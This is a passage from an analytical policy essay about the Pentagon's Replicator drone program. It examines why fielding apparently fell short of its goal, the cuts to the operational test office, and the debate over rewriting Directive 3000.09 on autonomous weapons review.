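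The Congressional Research Service then cited Allen's talk as evidence that the Pentagon had "fielded only hundreds" by summer 2025. Allen had said "delivered", and he was describing the situation about two months before the deadline. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the Congressional Research Service. All three sources rest on Allen's round figure, so they are not independent counts.

A serving official gave a similar number a week after Allen. Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, told reporters on 28 August, "We were able to field hundreds, not multiple 1,000s." Aviation Today understood her to mean Switchblade 600 munitions that had gone to a single customer, which she wouldn't name. If so, the total for all of Replicator's systems could be higher.

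The number of drones fielded probably fell short of the goal of "multiple thousands", which means at least 2,000. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Air Force Times, January 2025) reported that the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, over half of them Switchblades, which left fewer than 1,500 systems of all other kinds. With fewer than 1,000 Switchblades in the field, the Pentagon needed more than 1,000 of these other systems to reach 2,000, or at least two-thirds of those planned. But Hicks had announced the second group of systems only nine months before the deadline, and some of that group were still prototypes.

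Allen's figure leaves a little room for a late surge. If the Pentagon had received 900 systems by the end of June 2025, it had averaged about 70 a month since deliveries began in May 2024. To reach 2,000 by the end of August, it would have needed 550 a month, about eight times the earlier rate. Pearson's remark suggests that deliveries did not rise that sharply, although factories do speed up once a production line is running.

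These are the best public figures for each count:

| Count | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 2,500 to 3,000 | Air Force Times, January 2025 |
| Contracted | Those delivered, plus "thousands more" | Allen, August 2025 |
| Delivered | Hundreds by June 2025 | Allen, August 2025 |
| Fielded | Hundreds by late August 2025, perhaps counting only Switchblades | Pearson, August 2025 |

Replicator may therefore have met its goal for buying drones but missed its goal for fielding them. Pearson called it a "prototype effort" and said DIU considered the problem met. That is a much easier standard than the one Hicks set in 2023.

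### What senior officials said

None of the more senior officials who spoke about Replicator's progress gave a number. In written testimony to the Senate on 18 June 2025, which Hicks and Sherman quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the initiative had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. Hegseth had little political reason to praise a Biden-era program, so his praise deserves some weight. But "toward" implies the Pentagon hadn't yet delivered and fielded that many, and the "thousands more" he also mentioned were in a budget he was asking Congress to pass.

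Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of Indo-Pacific Command, was supposed to be Replicator's main customer. At a forum in December 2025, the moderator suggested that Paparo didn't have the "hundreds and hundreds" of drones Replicator was going to give him, and asked for an update. "It's alive," Paparo replied, according to the Reagan Foundation transcript. He described simulations and live exercises but didn't say how many drones he had. Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) concluded that he was referring to wargames when he said "alive".

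Hicks and Sherman find Paparo's answer reassuring and quote him as saying that the work was making "even greater strides". In the transcript, that remark covers a list of things, including cyber operations and long-range strike, and Paparo immediately added, "Not enough for me." He was half joking, since he said he was paid never to be satisfied. Neither remark helps much in determining how many drones arrived.

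Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left in January 2025, but that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by August or, if it didn't, why. They suggest that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then. That is plausible, given the contracts Allen described, and it would mean that Replicator met its goal late.

The Pentagon could say how many drones arrived but hasn't. After the deadline, an official told DefenseScoop that the department was ensuring a "successful transition" of proven systems, and declined to discuss numbers or cost. The Washington Times reports that the exact count is classified and that even some executives with Replicator contracts never learned the target.

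In January 2025 the military was still deciding where to station the drones, according to Air Force Times. Most had a fairly short range, so they would have trouble reaching a fight in the Pacific unless a ship carried them. A Switchblade with a trained unit in Hawaii counts as fielded, even though it may be thousands of kilometers from any target it was meant for.

### Two late budgets

Hicks's team planned to spend about $500 million in fiscal 2024 and the same in fiscal 2025. Congress provided neither half on time.

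Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, but Congress didn't pass the defense budget until March 2024. For Replicator that year, the Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to move money from fiscal 2023 and another $200 million in the 2024 budget, for a total of $500 million. But Hicks and Sherman write that appropriators put the money directly into the 2024 budget rather than wait to approve the transfer separately, and that the budget's published figure was deliberately lower than the real one. The $300 million and $200 million may therefore overlap, although Air Force Times also gives about $500 million for the first year.

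The budget was six months late, but this probably delayed Replicator by closer to three months, since Hicks didn't approve the first systems until late December. The fastest contracts then took another three to four months, which left roughly 14 months to build the drones and train units to use them. Greenwalt had estimated that a company needs 18 to 24 months just to set up a production line. If he was right, only systems already in production could arrive in large numbers by August 2025.

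Fiscal 2025 was worse because Congress never passed a regular defense budget. Instead, for the first time, it put the Pentagon on a stopgap budget, known as a continuing resolution, for the full year. Stopgap budgets largely freeze each budget line at the previous year's level, which especially hurts programs that are supposed to grow. Hicks had also told the services to find their own money for new hardware in the second group, which is difficult under a freeze.

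In April 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million. Congress provided another $500 million, which looks like the missing half, in a separate law that the president signed on 4 July, eight weeks before the August deadline. Hicks and Sherman quote the purpose of the July money as "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities", so lawmakers evidently thought funding was a factor in the delays. Even at Replicator's fastest contracting speed, the Pentagon couldn't have turned that money into drones in time.

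This is strong evidence that the budget contributed to the shortfall, but the budget doesn't explain all of it. Aditi Kumar told the Brookings audience that Replicator's leaders hadn't seen money as the constraint at the outset. DIU also received $983 million of its own in fiscal 2024 and put some of it into autonomous systems. And if thousands of drones were already on contract by June, the Pentagon had found a way to order them, unless "on contract" included optional purchases that it hadn't yet funded. Allen didn't say whether it did.

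### What $1 billion could buy

The number of systems that Replicator could afford depends on their average cost, including everything else that the money had to cover:

| Average cost per system | Systems for $1 billion | Systems for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $200,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| $333,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| $400,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| $500,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

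The plan for 2,500 to 3,000 systems implies an average cost of about $333,000 to $400,000 per system. The Wall Street Journal put the price of a Switchblade 600 far lower, at about $100,000. At that price, 1,500 Switchblades would cost $150 million, or 15 percent of the budget for about half of the systems. Kumar gave a higher range of $150,000 to $200,000 for American drones in general and wanted to lower it to between $10,000 and $50,000. Even at $200,000 each, the 1,500 Switchblades would cost $300 million.

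The other $700 million to $850 million had to cover the boats and long-range weapons, which presumably cost much more than a Switchblade, though the Pentagon hasn't published what it paid for them. Kumar said that "a lot of our resources" went into data libraries, software for controlling the drones and a series of trials to make it all work together. Some of the money also went to bets on new companies. These investments may prove useful later, but they added little to the count in August 2025.

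So price alone didn't prevent the Pentagon from buying 2,000 systems, although the Journal's sources said some were too expensive to buy in the numbers needed. Price matters more when combined with the late budget. At the planned average cost, the first $500 million would buy only 1,250 to 1,500 systems. Waiting until July 2025 for the other half would have been enough to miss the goal, unless the Pentagon spent the first half mainly on its cheapest drones.

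High prices also kept the goal modest. Allen thought the Army and Marines probably needed about ten times as many drones as Replicator delivered, which would cost several billion dollars at these prices.

### Factories

The plan depended heavily on AeroVironment, which was supposed to make over half of the systems. The company had been making only a handful of Switchblades, and the Army announced in 2024 that it would buy more than 1,000 over the next year. In March 2025, Hicks and Sherman note, AeroVironment reported that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had shut down some of its manufacturing and logistics. They caution that it was only one of several suppliers. But given its share of production, a stoppage there would have set the plan back more than a stoppage at any other supplier. They don't estimate how much the shutdowns reduced munitions production.

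The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people who had worked with or on Replicator, and they disagreed about which companies were to blame. Some in the defense industry said that DIU had favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes. In a follow-up article in The Washington Times (2025), a former official made nearly the opposite complaint, that traditional contractors often can't raise production quickly but venture-backed firms can. Both types of company compete for the same contracts, so some of this is probably rivalry. However, the Journal's report independently supports the complaint about prototypes, because it found that some systems were unfinished when Replicator chose them.

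Kumar said that Replicator's quantities were too small to put real stress on supply chains, which suggests that parts weren't generally scarce. If she is right, the trouble was in particular factories or in orders that reached them too late.

### Software

Kumar said "the real challenge ended up being on the software side." She admitted that she had concentrated on getting more hardware out after Hicks's announcement and wished she had thought about software earlier. A Defense One commentary (2026) on why Replicator failed also lists trouble connecting the drones to the military's existing command systems.

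This convincingly explains why the drones didn't work well together, but it explains less of the shortfall. A Switchblade with a trained operator counts as fielded even if it can't work with other systems. But an uncrewed boat meant to navigate by itself may not be ready until its software is, so software could have delayed the boats. DIU paused one software contract after accidents at sea, but not until the summer of 2025, too late to account for much of the shortfall.

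### The new administration

One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office, because it was a Biden-era program. Another said that the services cut their purchases during the transition and that DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate.

The first claim is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's testimony in June of that year. Allen also recalled seeing photographs of Hegseth looking at Replicator drones in Poland. But a program can have the secretary's praise and still lose the daily attention of a deputy who has staked her reputation on it. Replicator had depended on that attention from the start, so losing it probably did some harm.

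The claim about purchases would be more useful if it were documented, and it could be checked against the dates of the services' orders. But a drop in orders in early 2025 wouldn't show that politics was the reason, because the stopgap budget could have had the same effect under any administration.

### Testing and the autonomy review

The public accounts of the shortfall don't name the review under Directive 3000.09 as a cause. The closest thing is a remark by Kumar at the end of the Brookings event. The moderator had asked whether five capabilities, such as a mesh of drones that could shoot down North Korean artillery fire over Seoul, might be achievable within five to ten years. Kumar thought the technology was feasible and the organizational and human side would probably take longest. In that side she included prototyping, testing, working through the "autonomy policy directive" and deciding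 where human judgment was appropriate.

Her remark shows that someone who helped run Replicator expected the directive to require real work. But she was talking about future weapons, and she didn't separate that work from ordinary testing.

Sources' silence about the review is only limited evidence that it didn't cause the shortfall, because officials treat its details as secret. But The Washington Times let some of its sources speak anonymously, and they complained about turf wars, the acquisition process and one another. If the review had held up hundreds of drones, it would be a little surprising that the newspaper reported none of these sources mentioning it, even vaguely.

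The Pentagon planned at least 1,250 Switchblades and, by Pearson's account, had fielded fewer than 1,000. So at least 250 of the missing systems were Switchblades, and possibly many more. As publicly described, neither the Switchblade nor the small reconnaissance drones needed the review.

Allen's description of the backlog also suggests that review didn't cause the shortfall. A munition still on the assembly line isn't waiting for the second approval, which permits fielding. The first approval could have caused an earlier delay if a service put off ordering a weapon until officials had approved its development. That might have happened with some of the classified long-range weapons, the Replicator systems most likely to have needed review. They were probably a small share of the total, but in a war with China a few dozen of them could matter more than several hundred camera drones.

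Ordinary testing is harder to rule out as a cause of the shortfall. Some industry sources told The Washington Times that the acquisition process made it nearly impossible to get from a contract to a fielded system in the time Hicks allowed. They may have meant tests and safety certification, or they may have meant paperwork. But the more specific reports describe too little testing before the Pentagon bought systems, and the Army choosing an older Switchblade to avoid a delay.

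### A dated history of each system

Whether a review delays fielding depends on when it happens as well as how long it takes. Suppose the Army orders 500 Sedges, the hypothetical loitering munition, in July 2024, and the first hundred leave the factory in March 2025. A six-month review from August 2024 to February 2025 delays nothing, because no munitions are ready to field. If the same review runs from March to September, it keeps a hundred finished munitions in storage and makes the Army miss the deadline.

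Even then, the reviewers might not be at fault. The Army may have sent its request late or without the test results the reviewers needed.

A useful history would therefore give these dates for every system on Replicator's list:

- when Hicks selected it, and when money for it became available;
- when the Pentagon ordered it, and how many it ordered;
- when each batch arrived;
- when testing began and ended, including any repeated tests;
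- when the service recorded an exemption from the autonomy review, or else when it submitted a complete request and when officials decided;
- when a trained unit had the system ready to use.

A long wait before the order would suggest that the budget and requirements processes caused the delay, and a long gap between the order and the first large batch would suggest that the factories did. Only finished drones waiting for a test or a signature would show that the checks delayed fielding.

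The services presumably have most of these dates in their contract and delivery records. If Congress asked, GAO could compile the dates and publish how long each stage took without revealing how many of each weapon the Pentagon has.

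## Did the checks last after Replicator's founders left?

The senior review of autonomous weapons remained in place after Replicator's founders left, at least formally. The Pentagon's operational test office also survived, but it lost about three-quarters of its civilian posts in 2025. New organizations with far more money have since taken over Replicator's drones, and the public documents about them are much clearer about who buys the drones than about who reviews them.

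Hicks thought speed and checks could coexist, but Replicator relied heavily on her personal attention. If the checks relied on it too, they should have weakened after she left office in January 2025.

### Where the drones went

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the group's initial budget at $225 million and the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for it at roughly $54 billion, more than 50 times Replicator's total cost.

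Major General Steven Marks, the group's director, told the Senate in *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that operators and engineers were working side by side and that hand-selected experts were stress-testing the technology to find its limits. This is useful because engineers can still change a design at that stage. But operational testing normally uses typical troops, and a drone that works for hand-selected experts may be too difficult for an ordinary soldier to use. Marks didn't mention Directive 3000.09 or the Pentagon's test office, but his subject was the drone industry, so we can't infer much from the omission.

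Replicator 2, the effort to defend against small drones, presumably moved to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created in August 2025 to lead the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force took over all department-wide research, development and testing on countering small drones. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership to fast-track acquisition*, the task force's director reports to the deputy secretary and can approve up to $50 million for each development effort.

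Hegseth issued another counter-drone memo in the fall of 2026. It was meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The senior autonomy review is probably not the main obstacle, since most of these weapons are exempt from it.

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put both DAWG and the task force under a new official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. He did this in a signed memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and directs most of the military's small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and swarming software.

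Three months later Hegseth announced a larger reorganization that would create Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy drones and use them in operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Owen West took leave from running DIU to become the team's chief executive. Each military service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

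West and his deputy set the deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's proposed authorities;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander;
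- by 1 October 2027, have the command ready for initial operations.

None of the reported deadlines concerns testing or weapons review. "Service-like authorities" could mean only the power to buy weapons, or also the services' duties to test them and have lawyers review them, so the talks with Congress would be the natural time to settle whether the command has those duties. West and his deputy added that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command might therefore start buying weapons before any law specifies its duties.

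The public documents assign responsibility as follows:

| Organization | Who answers for testing | Who answers for the autonomy review |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG | Not stated, though its own experts stress-test systems | Not stated |
| Task Force 401 | The task force, for department-wide counter-drone work | Not stated |
| Manager for unmanned systems | The manager, with the services' support | Not stated |
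| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not stated | Not stated |

Directive 3000.09 applies across the Pentagon, so the blanks in the last column don't mean anyone is exempt. A weapon that needed the review under DIU also needs it under DAWG. But someone has to recognize that a weapon is autonomous and request the review, and each reorganization makes it less clear who is responsible for doing so.

### One official who buys, tests and classifies

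Under the June memo, the manager for unmanned systems decides when drones are ready for mass production, oversees their operational testing and sets their safety certification standards. The manager also makes classification decisions about drones and leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress about them.

This arrangement could fix a problem with Replicator, where different offices bought the drones and the software connecting them. The new manager is responsible for both and should be able to see when the combination needs the senior review.

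The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. No comparable power was made public under Replicator. William Greenwalt's proposal to keep testing drones after troops have them depends on someone being able to withdraw a bad one, which the manager can now do. The manager must brief the deputy secretary every quarter on operational test results.

But the same official is under orders to deliver drones quickly. "Speed of execution is paramount," Hegseth wrote in the memo. Suppose testers find in September that Sedge, a hypothetical loitering munition, confuses tractors with tanks, and the manager has promised the deputy secretary 5,000 of them by December. The manager can halt Sedge and break the promise, or decide that the test was unrepresentative, classify the result and explain the program to Congress. Nothing suggests that any manager has done the latter,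 but the design is weak because it lets one person control the evidence about their own performance.

Hegseth set up an executive board to guide the manager. The deputy secretary, who can waive the senior review, chairs it. Its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, all of whom vote in the review. Replicator's steering group, led by Hicks and Admiral Grady, had a similar overlap. The board's listed members do not include the under secretary for policy or the director of operational testing, but the deputy secretary can add others.

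The under secretary for policy doesn't help run the drone program. That could be good, because it leaves one reviewer who is outside the program and can block an autonomous weapon at either stage. However, Hegseth also told the under secretary to coordinate all policy on uncrewed systems with the manager, which gives the manager a formal say in the rules that cover the manager's own products.

### The cut to the test office

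Congress created DOT&E, the operational test office, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. Its staff check whether the services' test plans are realistic, then give the defense secretary and Congress their own judgment of the results. The office doesn't run most tests itself.

On 27 May 2025, three months before Replicator's deadline, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. He put the office's senior civilians on leave immediately and gave officials seven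 days to end its contractor support.

Sources give different figures for the testing office's staff before the cut. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported 94 people, including 82 civilians. GAO auditors counted 126 authorized civilian posts, according to an August 2026 letter from lawmakers that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. The figures presumably differ because many posts were vacant.

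| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Civilians actually employed | 82 | No more than 30 |
| Military personnel | 12 | 15 |
| Programs on the office's oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per authorized civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The office dropped about a third of its programs, but each remaining post has nearly three times as many to cover as before. The number of programs per person employed rose less, from about 3.2 to 5.8. GAO reported in June 2026 that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

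According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO also found that the staff couldn't reach the central collection of test data for about two months, because a contractor managed it. They also lost access to some of the secure rooms needed for classified work, which matters for programs like Replicator, whose long-range weapons are secret. GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

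Hegseth could fairly reply that the services still test their own weapons and that a second layer of oversight can waste time. But an independent office may judge the same faults more severely than the service that wants the weapon, as the Predator's tests showed.

The cut probably affected Replicator less than these numbers suggest, because the office had apparently published no evaluation of Replicator's systems even before the cut.

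The effect on Replicator's successors could be greater. The law requires the office to oversee the largest programs, but Hegseth's June 2026 memo leaves existing programs of that size outside the drone manager's portfolio. Many fast programs use the middle-tier pathway, which is outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110. An order to eliminate "non-statutory" functions makes oversight of middle-tier programs especially easy to cut, because no law explicitly requires it.

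The Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, the lawmakers wrote. They asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and share any analysis behind the staff cuts, with answers due on 26 August. As of May, the office hadn't sent Congress a report on the effects of the reorganization. That report was due within 60 days of the year's spending law, according to Military Times.

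### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review of the directive every year after that.

The memorandum doesn't specify which clauses to change, but it requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit a four-part policy. One part, "adoption", requires officials to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another, "assurance", requires them to test AI systems rigorously and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could cite the first instruction to justify abolishing the senior review, or the second to justify strengthening it.

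The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed", and the meaning of "as needed" may turn out to be important. Suppose the Army wants Sedge to choose its own targets after the enemy jams its radio link, when nobody can monitor or correct it. If "as needed" means during the attack, this version of Sedge would fail the requirement, though the 2023 directive would let officials approve it. If fixing the software before the next attack is enough, Sedge would pass. The memorandum doesn't mention the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it doesn't require officials to keep the phrase or call for them to remove it.

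Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of a series of gates. Hicks made a very similar argument about Replicator, and both arguments have the same limit, since officials still have to wait for test results.

A yearly review is new, since the Pentagon had gone more than ten years between the 2012 and 2023 editions. It could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also make them less predictable. Nettle, the hypothetical munition whose rules changed halfway through its development, was meant to illustrate something that happens occasionally. The directive could now be reviewed three times during a weapon's three-year development, and the weapon's makers might not know at the start what the second approval would require.

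No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the new text without publishing it. By law it must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else. A clause-by-clause comparison with the 2023 edition is therefore impossible for now.

Some anonymous websites say that the Pentagon exempted Replicator from review in January 2026. This is unconfirmed, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Replicator portfolio had already moved to DAWG by then, so an exemption in Replicator's name would have been odd. In March the Congressional Research Service described the senior review as still in force and mentioned no exemption. Neither NSPM-11 nor Hegseth's June memo mentions one. The claim may come from a January order on a different matter,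 described by the Arms Control Association, which required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

### Arguments for and against a rewrite

The main argument for a rewrite is that the technology is changing quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy could be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The White House also blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but gave no example of a weapon the directive had delayed.

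Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, worries about what a hurried rewrite would remove. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, which Senator Gallego's office (2026) published, he asked six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting advice from causing friendly fire?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allies' territory?
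3. How is it balancing quick adoption against the risk that an adversary will manipulate these weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Has the Pentagon briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory or passing through it, and how often does it do so?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does DAWG have its own staff for this?

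The second and third questions contain an argument that was mostly missing from the debate over Replicator. Gallego worries that an enemy will deliberately cause an autonomous weapon to make a mistake, while critics usually worry that the weapon will make one by itself. If China could trick an American drone into sinking a Philippine fishing boat, for example, it might get American forces expelled from bases they would need in a war. A weapon that is accurate in ordinary tests could still be easy to fool, which is a good reason to keep the directive's requirement to test weapons against an adaptive enemy. It is less clearly a reason to oppose rewriting the directive, since a new edition could strengthen that requirement.

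Gallego hadn't heard back when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later, though his deadline hadn't yet passed. A Pentagon official told the outlet that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This repeats the common misconception that the directive requires a human in the loop. It is also doubtful as a description of practice, because Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes.

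Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less alarmed than Gallego. He said the current text was written to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. Outside groups were divided over the memorandum. Rocco welcomed it on behalf of an advocacy group in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The privacy group EPIC criticized its treatment of civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

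### Changing only the definitions

Just Security proposes a middle course of keeping the directive's structure but clarifying its terms. The Pentagon would explain how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, and where AI that plans operations and proposes actions to commanders fits among the directive's categories. Just Security also argues that public debate needs clearer terms, because contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and lawmakers can't supervise weapons if the Pentagon, the companies and the public all mean different things by "autonomous". The official's reply to NOTUS lends some support to this point.

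Clearer definitions would help most with borderline weapons such as Sedge, whose makers now decide for themselves whether a tank that has moved still counts as the one a soldier chose. But clearer definitions wouldn't limit waivers or require the Pentagon to disclose how many weapons it has reviewed.

CSIS proposes a more ambitious change of definition. Its analysts argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone that explodes, even though the decision to attack increasingly comes from software that combines sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further intervention by an operator, whether that agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

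The 2023 directive may already cover such software when it sends munitions to attack without human approval. The CSIS version has the advantage of counting the software as a weapon by itself, so the office that bought it couldn't say it had bought only software. The word "capable" could also settle the case of a Sedge that has an autonomous mode its crews are ordered never to use. It would count as autonomous because it has the mode, whatever the Army intended.

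CSIS then takes the idea too far by saying the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only recommends targets to a person, or even one that decides which unit gets ammunition first. The narrower definition seems much better. If all such programs needed three senior signatures at each of two stages, the review would become the bottleneck that its opponents already say it is, and officials would probably respond with blanket approvals.

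The CSIS analysts want the military to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, because Russia is learning from its use in Ukraine, and they recommend DAWG to lead the work. The Pentagon can widen the definition and still field systems faster, but only if it has enough people to examine the additional software.

### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill would put much of the directive into law. The committee finished drafting it on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the autonomy provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

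The bill would write the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or end an attack. Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. These requirements seem stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows officials to approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can call back. Depending on the final wording, a jammed Sedge might have to break off its attack instead of choosing a target.

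A law would also be harder to change than a directive. Hegseth can reissue Directive 3000.09 with a signature, and under NSPM-11 officials will reconsider it every year. If Congress wrote the review into law, a future secretary could not abolish it without Congress. But Congress would also be slow to fix a badly drafted definition.

The bill would require the test office to ensure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The office's 30 civilians already have 173 programs to watch, and they could do little of the new work unless Congress also pays for more staff.

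The full Senate hadn't taken up the bill by mid-June, and it still wasn't law in late October. Separately, Project Agincourt's leaders were preparing on 30 November in case Congress didn't pass the legislation they wanted for Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Did Replicator cause any of this?

DAWG's drone portfolio includes the systems it inherited from Replicator. The Pentagon may also have learned from Replicator to give drones a more permanent office. Defense One contrasts DAWG's firmer position with that of Replicator, a pilot program that sat "precariously" under DIU.

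The evidence shows only that the other changes came after Replicator. Hegseth's memo creating the drone manager cites four executive orders and his own July 2025 memo on drones, but not Replicator. In NSPM-11, the White House complains about bureaucracy and dependence on single AI vendors. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had taken what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute and the rapid progress of AI explain the timing of the rewrite better than Replicator does, since its two-year run had ended the previous summer.

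The test office cut also has a separate explanation. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review that led to the cut. That team sought savings across the government, and nobody has produced evidence that Replicator's deadline influenced the decision.

Replicator might still have contributed to the weakening of the checks. Hicks had promised no new bureaucracy, so Replicator created no permanent office to make sure that fast programs got proper testing and review. When she left, the next leaders inherited Replicator's contracts and drones, but no office to protect the checks.

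Such an office probably would not have made much difference, however. The test office had four decades of history, a legal guarantee of independence and supporters in both parties, and Hegseth cut it with a two-page memo. Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defense act by requiring him to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office by two-thirds.
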